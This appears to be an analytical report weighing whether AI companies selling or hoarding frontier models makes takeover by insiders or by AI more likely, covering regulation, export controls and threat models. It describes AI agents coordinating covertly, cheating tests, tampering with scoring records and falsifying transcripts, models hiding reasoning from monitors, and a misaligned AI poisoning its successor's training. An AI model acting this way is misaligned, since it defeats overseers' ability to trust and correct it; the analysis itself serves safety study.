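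An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed to releasing its strongest models or to keeping them internal.

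The report has more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news report, so it is good evidence that the two companies were seriously debating the question. It is much weaker evidence of what most staff thought or what the executives would decide. The companies have thousands of employees, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a journalist.

Four months earlier, Altman had said of OpenAI's best AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands", according to Big Technology. OpenAI's later conduct doesn't necessarily contradict him, since a company can intend to release a model and still use it privately for months first. But he gave no deadline, so it is hard to say what would contradict him. A more useful promise would have set a maximum time between the day OpenAI's staff started using a model and the day customers could buy it, a gap that was six months for GPT-4. By November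 Altman was also promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

### What investors can demand

Shareholders can't order a company to sell its best model. American courts generally leave business decisions to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Both are registered in Delaware, where shareholders can sue over that balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors who withheld a model because they honestly thought it dangerous would have a strong defence.

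Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, which makes some kinds of hoarding harder to hide. A listed company has to tell investors about known trends likely to affect its revenue substantially, so Anthropic couldn't quietly stop selling AI. It could probably keep one better model to itself for months without announcing it, as long as it didn't mislead investors and its other models kept selling.

Investors have more power through money than through the courts. Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it currently earns, and a company that needs to raise money can't ignore its share price. But investors want revenue and don't much care which model it comes from. If a company can keep sales growing with smaller models trained on its best one, its shareholders have little reason to demand that it sell the best one.

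Some investors will fund a company that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence announced in June 2024 that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, and by November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product. That month its chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan. He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

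The $3 billion is also small for this industry, enough to cover about four weeks of Anthropic's current spending on computing and infrastructure. Patient investors let Safe Superintelligence choose whether to sell its AI, but so far it operates on a much smaller scale than Anthropic.

### What staff can refuse

OpenAI's staff overruled its board once, in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome because they were about to sell shares at a high price.

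Employees would be harder to unite against releasing a model, or against hoarding one. Those who spoke to Mills disagreed about whether the problem could be solved, and many of their colleagues own shares whose value depends on sales. Several of those interviewed said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit before safety. The employees would have had less reason to take that fear to a journalist if they had felt sure they could stop a release.

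Staff can also tell the authorities what they know. This matters more when a company keeps a model to itself, because users and researchers can't examine the model and employees may be the only people who know if it behaves dangerously. California requires large developers to let certain staff report concerns anonymously and to send them monthly updates on what the company has found. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so a programmer who merely saw something alarming might not qualify. New York's equivalent law has no such protections.

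### What customers can change

Customers mostly influence the terms on which companies sell. Anthropic admitted that it was losing goodwill by storing Fable customers' data for 30 days, and by November it was letting eligible customers opt out while it built a system to check for misuse in data held on customers' own computers. Many users had also complained that the safeguards blocked harmless questions, and Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards.

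Customers got these changes because they could switch to another company. They can't bargain in the same way over a model they don't know exists. If every leading company holds back its best model, customers also have no better one to switch to.

Customers also could do nothing when a government intervened. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when it had to switch the model off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to force such a shutdown a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own AI.

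### How Washington stopped two sales

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic cut off all its customers. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

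The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The government can therefore use the same power against a company that sells nothing, at least if some of its researchers are foreign. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

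Sobhan reported that the Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government thus gained some say over models Anthropic had not yet released.

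OpenAI ran into the same difficulty while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and expected that it might have to release it in stages. It did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

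OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The Information reported that Altman told staff agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly. He may have been right, since OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch, once it had what Fortune (2026) called a green light from the government.

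In both cases the state overrode a company that wanted to sell, but only for a few weeks. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had meanwhile set up a more regular process. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they offer it to trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, decides which models qualify. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

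It is hard to tell how voluntary the process is in practice. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), which does not name them.

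During the 30-day review before release, the developer can usually keep using the model for its own research while its customers wait. Rivals are only months behind, so an extra month of private use adds significantly to a leader's advantage. A government could avoid this by limiting the developer's own use until the review is over.

### Secrets the state may want kept

In cryptography, the government was worried about the research itself. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials in 2026 that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials also feared that China would steal the work.

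In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, but couldn't establish whether every company had agreed. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed these accounts.

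In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said they had found none in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

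Both companies had published proofs in other areas of mathematics, but they withheld the details of these discoveries. The danger of publishing gave them an obvious reason, whatever the NSA had asked. They could still choose whether to continue the research. If a small team did so in contact with the agency, the result would resemble the secret state project that Kokotajlo imagined, with a company paying for the AI. The NSA's public conduct is evidence against this, because it warned organisations to move to stronger encryption, which would make the discoveries less useful for spying.

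### China's draft controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that developers would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers a simpler licence for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until it publishes a final list, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

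Washington's June order stopped foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's control, whereas the Chinese draft would let foreigners use Chinese models but make it harder to give them copies. If Beijing applied the draft rules strictly, a developer such as Moonshot would have a reason to stop publishing weights and sell access instead. The simpler licence for open-source exports suggests that the government doesn't want to push companies very far in that direction.

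### Laws that reach inside the company

A company that never sells a model avoids most of the duties that come with a sale. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, and they require a public report on the model only when that happens. Large developers must still explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must send the state a confidential summary every quarter.

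The European Union's AI Act also covers a system that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this would include most internal use of a general-purpose model, because the company has to connect the model to other software to make it useful. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but they think a company couldn't rely on this exemption while using AI to develop its next commercial product.

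| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about models in internal use | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | A general account of safety procedures |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |
| Who judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new report | The company | The company | The company |

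Kwon and Casper found three gaps. The first is that the laws leave important boundaries unclear. The two American states require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term. A company can gradually expand its use of a model from a few experiments to much of its research, with no clear point at which the duty begins.

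The second gap is that internal models can change faster than companies report on them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. If the company treats each change as minor, it may not have to tell anyone until the next quarterly summary, even though the model can now do far more.

The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for almost everything they know. California and New York get summaries without the test results behind them, and European regulators get a detailed report only when a model goes on the market. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know there was something to ask for. By comparison, American nuclear power plants have government inspectors on site.

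Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose details about their internal models, including how long they work without human guidance, how many employees can use them, and how much of the company's computing power they use. They warn that if a company publicly revealed that it had shifted many of its chips to its own research, competitors might hurry to shift theirs too. They would therefore share sensitive details only with regulators or trusted outside experts.

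Even where the duties are clear, the penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The state rules also might not last. In June, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

California's law also treats sellers and hoarders differently, perhaps unintentionally. Its duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Anthropic and OpenAI easily qualify. A project that trained an equally powerful model on investors' money and sold nothing would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to send the state quarterly summaries.

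## Takeover by the people who run the project

The leaders of an AI project would need more than the best AI to take control of a state. They would have to gain abilities that others lack, replace the people whose cooperation they would normally need, avoid notice, disable or capture the government, and then keep power. Hoarding the AI helps with some of these steps and selling it helps with others.

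| Step | Easier by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gain abilities others lack | Hoarding | Rivals and defenders have nothing comparable |
| Replace people who could refuse | Hoarding inside the project, selling outside it | Armies and ministries use AI that someone has sold them |
| Avoid notice | Hoarding the best model while selling others | Sales explain the chips, and nobody outside tests the best model |
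| Disable the government | Hoarding | The government can't prepare |
| Capture the government from within | Selling | Sales bring money, allies and dependent customers |
| Hold on | Either | A hoarder faces weaker challengers, but a seller is harder to do without |

### Abilities that others lack

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a very small group seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Senior figures in a project or a government could keep exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

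Exclusive access matters because many of these abilities give less of an advantage when other people have them too. An AI that finds security flaws is much less useful to an attacker if defenders have already used it to fix those flaws, which is why Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos. Selling AI widely therefore limits what a project's leaders can do to everyone else.

The risk also depends on how many people inside the project can use the AI. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few people such as the chief executive and the board. If only five people can use a model, the other employees know little more about what it can do than the public does, whereas many will know if thousands have access. A company that shares an unreleased model with all its staff may therefore be less dangerous than one that sells good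 models but reserves a better one for its executives.

Selling the best model narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders but doesn't close it. Developers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, in their research, but the versions they sell refuse harmful requests.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse orders, and a ruler who loses enough of them loses power. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company would have been worth little without them. A walkout would do much less harm to a company whose AI does most of the work. Stix and colleagues add that trade unions would have little leverage over such a company, and that it could train its AI systems not to strike.

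A hoarder can replace its own staff in this way. But the soldiers and officials who could stop a coup work for the government, and armies and ministries normally get a company's AI because the government buys it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the people who built them. A company that sold nothing would have no such robots in the army.

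A commercial product has already shown a crude form of built-in loyalty. In February 2025, Grok 3, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a standing instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this, according to Stix and colleagues. Members of the public had found the instruction because they could question the chatbot themselves.

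So selling AI exposes some hidden loyalties, but probably not the most dangerous ones. A loyalty trained into the AI that affected its behaviour only during a political crisis would be much harder to find than a written instruction. The army might also use a different version from the one the public tests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outsiders audit AI systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

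### Avoiding notice

Plots often fail because somebody talks. If each conspirator independently has a 2% chance of talking, a plot involving 100 people has an 87% chance of being exposed, and a plot involving five has a 10% chance. AI that does the work of the other 95 makes secrecy much easier.

A hoarder can also hide how good its AI is. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could make very rapid progress through better software alone, without building new data centres that outsiders would notice. When a company sells each new model, thousands of people test it and governments get a rough idea of what is coming, but there may be no warning if the company keeps its models to itself.

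Hiding the whole project is harder. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. A company would have the same difficulty, and would also have to explain why it had so many chips and no customers.

A company that sells AI doesn't have to explain why it hires researchers and buys chips, because everyone expects it to. If it moved some of those chips to a private project, customers might notice only slower service. The best-hidden project may therefore be one at a company that sells AI but keeps a much stronger model for its leaders.

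Regulators and boards could look for warning signs, such as executives using large amounts of computing power for work that nobody reviews, or a model that only one small team may examine. Stix and colleagues want companies to set rules for who may use internal models and for what, create a board to oversee internal use, and tell governments what the models can do, which is much more than current laws on internal use require. Governments could offer energy and better security in return.

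### Disabling or capturing the government

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides the existing political and military authorities. That could be the project's leader or a single engineer who has planted a secret way of controlling the system. Hoarding makes such a coup easier because the government would have no comparable AI to defend itself with. But the plotters would need an AI far better than anything the state could buy or build.

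The company Kokotajlo imagined gains control through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, so it never has to fight the US government. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he also lists lobbying for rules that keep competitors out as a way for a company to lengthen its lead. Political influence could therefore strengthen the technical advantage that helped produce it.

Selling AI can pay for lobbying. One percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $680 million a year, while all companies and other groups spend roughly $5 billion a year lobbying the federal government. A seller also has customers who would object if the government shut it down.

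Money on this scale buys influence, but far less than control. Banks and oil companies have lobbied heavily for decades and still lose important votes. Kokotajlo's scenario requires either that AI make political persuasion much more effective than it is now or that officials become dependent on the company. A reader of his review suggested that controlling half of the world's output would be enough to take over by force, and treated this as an upper limit on what a takeover requires, but nobody has a good estimate of the lower limit.

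### When the state depends on its supplier

Leaders can gain power over a government without planning to. Stix and colleagues describe an "unintentional" seizure of power, in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for its most important strategic work. Officials might start by asking the AI for advice and end up approving whatever it recommends. The people who control the AI would then have much of the government's power.

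The market for AI is already concentrated. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a warning that established companies could use exclusive supply deals and control over computing power to squeeze out new ones. Still, customers are much safer with three possible suppliers than with one.

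The strength of a threat to cut off a customer depends mainly on how long the customer would take to find a replacement. Suppose a ministry would lose $200 million a month without AI. If it can switch suppliers in a week, it would lose about $50 million. If switching takes a year because the ministry has built all its procedures around one company's system, it would lose $2.4 billion. The company would lose only the fees the ministry pays.

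A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when the customer has alternatives. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised the government's position. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

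In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Anthropic's models but could not use its other powers to punish the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she blocked measures that told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with it. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, in what *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) describes as a separate case. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the court accepted the Pentagon's central argument, that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

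Anthropic couldn't dictate terms to the Pentagon because the Pentagon could use other suppliers. If the armed forces had depended entirely on Anthropic's models, the company's policy on autonomous weapons might have become the country's policy. But the company's refusal also limited what officials could do with its AI. Having several suppliers and independent courts helps guard against overbearing companies and governments.

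Barnett thinks governments could reverse the growth of AI companies' influence, but would struggle to reverse society's dependence on AI. He also expects the companies' influence to worsen the effects of that dependence. A government should therefore secure a second supplier before AI becomes essential to its work, while it can still easily change course.

### Holding on

New rulers have to stop other people from removing them. This is easier for a hoarder, because its opponents never had its AI. A seller's customers have had it, but only through rented access, which the new rulers could end immediately. Customers are therefore less able to resist than they seem. The most important opponents would be rival developers with their own models and anyone who had already downloaded a good open-weight model.

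But a seller may be harder to remove. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how people might hesitate to shut down a superintelligence that had become part of their infrastructure. The same hesitation would protect the people who controlled it. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on one company's AI, overthrowing its leaders could mean losing those services. A hoarder has no such protection, and unless its AI can replace the people outside the project, it still needs them to supply chips, electricity and food.

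### A secret national project

Discovery is also a risk for a hoarder, because its own government could seize the AI and a foreign government could attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines these dangers for a state, using the example of an American project to build superintelligence before China does.

People who favour an American project to build superintelligence assume that the first country to succeed gains a decisive military advantage, and that other countries understand this. If so, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. They could also try to steal the work, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb.

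The project won't keep its lead if rivals can steal its results, but preventing theft gives them a stronger reason to attack. Strict security could also make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the work in a few places. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could hide the project, since its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. China might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time to make its AI safe.

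If the project succeeded, it would endanger the country that ran it. An AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Because the project would be secret and rushed, voters and legislators would have little chance to set limits on it. The American monopoly on atomic bombs was less dangerous at home because the bombs needed crews and a civilian commission had custody of them. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should, but they doubt that developers could work out how to ensure this during a race.

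They compare the choice facing the two countries to a game in which each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these numbers, holding back is better if *p* is more than one-ninth, so a country needs only slight trust in its rival, which inspections could provide.

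The result depends on how much a country values being the only one with superintelligence. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman justify the lower number by arguing that war, loss of control and a coup at home could each ruin the winner. This is persuasive if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, which they assume without argument. If AI improves more gradually, rivals have less reason to attack the project and its leaders have less power to abuse.

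A company with an equally large lead would face similar threats even if it sold access to some of its models. But selling can make such a lead less likely by helping rivals keep up and letting governments see what is coming.

### Less monopoly, more of a race

Helping rivals keep up leaves the leading developer less time to make its AI safe. Bostrom considers a developer that has a working superintelligence but needs six more months to make it safe. If its lead were about two months, the current gap between the leading companies, a rival could overtake it four months before it finished. With a ten-month lead, it could finish the safety work and still be four months ahead, but its leaders would also have more time to seize power.

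Bostrom expected openness about science and code to make a monopoly less likely, so his argument favours openness on the narrow question of whether a project's leaders will seize power. But he thought the political effects of closer competition would probably raise the risk of human extinction and similar disasters on balance, apart from the harm to work on controlling AI. Openness would also make a singleton less likely, and he feared that a world of many independent powers might be unable to stop one of them from releasing a catastrophic weapon.

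Selling access lets outsiders see what an AI can do but not how it works. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation easier, because a government could see when and where to intervene. He expected openness about code to make it harder, because the technology would be spread among many groups and countries. A company that sells access while keeping its methods secret is therefore relatively easy to nationalise. This makes it easier for a government to stop company leaders who want to seize power, but also easier for government leaders to seize power themselves by taking over the company.

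A company can also stop selling whenever it likes. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can reverse its policy of openness, the policy isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI. A company might sell every model until it builds one that could give it a decisive advantage, then keep that one for itself.

### When selling is the more dangerous course

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because safety depends on whether people can hold those who control AI to account and challenge their decisions. Selling AI is more dangerous than hoarding it when selling weakens these checks more than it spreads AI's power.

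A company could make a takeover possible by selling AI to only one faction. Suppose it supplied a president's office, the police and the army, but not the legislature, the courts or the press. The president could then replace uncooperative officials with obedient AI, and anyone who might object would have nothing comparable. If the company kept the AI to itself, the president would still need those officials. The company might expect to share power with its customer, much as the East India Company did when it backed one side in a local struggle.

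A government could create the same situation by deciding who may buy. In June, the US government approved the first 20 or so customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. There is no evidence that it chose them for political reasons, but a future administration could use the same power to approve its allies and reject its critics. Published rules and a right of appeal would make this harder.

Selling AI is also more dangerous than hoarding it if one company's AI runs a country's weapons or police and the government can neither inspect nor replace it. If that AI were secretly loyal to the company's leaders, it could give them a force inside the state that they would not have if they had hoarded it. The government could avoid this by keeping the most critical systems under human control, or by dividing them among suppliers that could check one another.

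A company that sells most of its models and hoards the best one could be more dangerous than a company that sells nothing. Its customers would pay for its chips, its products would account for its spending, and its political allies would defend it. A company that sells nothing would need a patient backer to fund the same work. The company hoarding its best model could reduce the danger by selling that model too, or by giving independent inspectors full access to it.

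Whether selling or hoarding is more dangerous depends mostly on the size of the project's lead. If its AI were years ahead of everyone else's, hoarding would probably be more dangerous, because nobody could resist the project. With a lead of only a few months, a project that hoarded its AI would have little chance of overpowering a state, but one that sold it could still become the one supplier the state couldn't replace.

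## Takeover by the AI itself

An AI could also take control against the wishes of the people who built it. It would need aims that differ from theirs, which researchers call misalignment, and a chance to act on those aims.

A company that sells an AI normally uses it in-house as well, so selling doesn't remove the dangers of internal use. It also adds new dangers, because society comes to depend on the AI and many copies work outside the company. If a company hoards the AI instead, the AI can work in-house for longer, and fewer outsiders see what it does.

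### An AI that builds its successor

In a 2025 report published by the safety group Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues worry most about an AI that does its developer's own research. While a customer's copy works with whatever the customer gives it, a copy inside the company may write training code, choose data for the next model and run experiments on the company's chips, possibly with fewer safeguards than the version on sale.

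Suppose such an AI has picked up an unintended aim during training and behaves well because staff would retrain it if they noticed the aim. Its managers come to trust it and give it more of the research. It makes small changes to the training data so that the next model shares its aim. The next model does even more of the work, including some of the safety checks on its own successor. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could distort safety research or plant weaknesses in the company's code.

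The AI would risk exposure each time it did this. If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each harmful change, independently of the others, an AI that makes ten has a one in ten billion chance of getting them all through. But catching a change exposes the AI only if staff recognise the change as sabotage. If they treat each one as an ordinary mistake, of the kind programmers correct every day, one of the ten still gets through on average, and the AI can keep trying.

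Some of the people Mills spoke to said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the systems that monitor them. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour before it does harm, so this would weaken one of their main checks. The sources are anonymous, and their claims don't establish that any model has tried to influence its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence in 2025 about how carefully companies supervised their internal systems.

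Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, at least for some kinds of misalignment, customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than internal use. That judgement applies to models with limited abilities and a society that could still manage without them.

### Work that people can't take back

*What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people might lose control of AI that they use everywhere. It is easier to train an AI to improve something measurable than to get what people actually want. For example, an AI that a police force trains to reduce the number of reported crimes might do so by discouraging people from reporting them. In Christiano's scenario, officials notice and correct such problems at first. As AI takes over more of the work, including measuring results, people find it harder to tell whether things are going well, and their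 judgement has less and less effect.

Christiano's essay also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, because appearing helpful is a good way to get it. They would keep cooperating while people could replace them. Later, once people could no longer run things without automated systems, a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack might cause many of those systems to fail at about the same time. The influence-seeking systems would then have little reason to keep cooperating. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that a version of this was perhaps the most plausible route to disaster he could see.

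*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and pays most of the taxes, a government can ignore its citizens with fewer consequences. Companies that use AI can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion to favour more AI. Each buyer might have a good reason to automate, since a firm that refused could lose to competitors that automated.

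If machines end up making the important decisions and people can't reverse this, the result is much the same as a takeover, though it may not be one in the usual sense because nobody has to seize anything.

Selling AI makes this kind of loss more likely because it puts AI into ordinary workplaces. A hoarder can cause it too, by using its AI to run businesses that replace everyone else's, but it would have to build or buy those businesses first. The strongest objection to both accounts is that slow changes give people time to respond. Hospitals, for instance, could keep enough staff who can work without AI and have them practise doing so. They would have to start early, because if a hospital stops training people for a job and 10% of those who can do it leave each year, only about 35% are left after ten years, and replacing a specialist can take another ten.

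### One model with many owners

Grace argued that an AI could become more capable than all of humanity without gaining a decisive advantage, because its copies might work for different people. A company could sell versions of its AI to thousands of organisations and adapt each to the buyer's goals. She wrote that this AI would in one sense have taken over the world, but its copies would be acting for much of society. One copy might represent a landlord and another the tenant. A hoarder's copies all work for the same owner and probably share access to its systems.

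The usual reply is that adapting a model for a customer changes it much less than it seems to. The copies normally share the same weights, and the customer adds only instructions and documents. If training gave the model an unintended aim, every customer's copy will have that aim.

Copies of an AI that share an aim may or may not cooperate, depending on the aim. If every copy wants the world's computers to do a certain thing, they all want the same outcome, so they have a reason to help one another. But copies that each want their own task to get the highest score may compete despite having identical aims, just as two equally selfish people do. Grace's argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI that cares about its own assignment than to one that cares about the state of the world.

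Copies can also be dangerous together without cooperating, because they can all fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use a copy that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail a day, and the other 990 organisations can help those affected. If every failure has the same cause, such as a particular kind of news event, all 1,000 copies fail on the same 1% of days. A test that measures only the average failure rate gives 1% in both cases.

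The best evidence so far on cooperation between copies comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test in separate computing environments that should have kept them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it over several days.

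Greenblatt (2026), in a post under the same title, says about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its records. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number at about 700, but also concludes that together the agents pursued goals none could have reached alone.

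The agents often understood that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. According to the newsletter Platformer, some also volunteered to end their own runs early to benefit the group, and agents falsified transcripts to hide what they were doing.

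The most worrying part is that none of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was about one in 170,000. A group of 1,200 people would probably include someone with unusual scruples or a grudge. Copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so if one is unlikely to report the others, they all are. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that an AI project might have no potential informers. But the agents didn't all behave alike. At least one refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious.

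Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI systems may be both better and much faster at coordinating than people. One incident is not enough to establish that, and it doesn't refute Grace. The agents were all doing similar tasks for one company, cheating helped them all, and they needed a message board. Copies working for rival customers would have conflicting instructions and fewer ways to communicate, so the incident is better evidence about a hoarder's copies than about a seller's.

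Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving copies of one model to owners with opposing interests, such as the two sides of a negotiation, and letting the copies exchange private messages. They could then measure how often a copy betrays its owner to help the other copy, and whether it reports a copy that offers to do so. They should repeat the experiment with two different models, because AIs from different developers might also join forces. Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems forming a coalition against humans, much as revolutionaries do, and his scenario doesn't require them to be copies.

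Grace's argument would offer little reassurance if copies betrayed their owners much more often for one another than for a different model. It would offer a lot if they stayed loyal even when cooperating would have benefited them. Researchers could also block messages between the copies to see whether they still coordinate by predicting what the others will do. The results would mean less if the copies realised they were being tested.

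### The incidents of 2026

Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Another unreleased OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains them without a live internet connection and can use a central system to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

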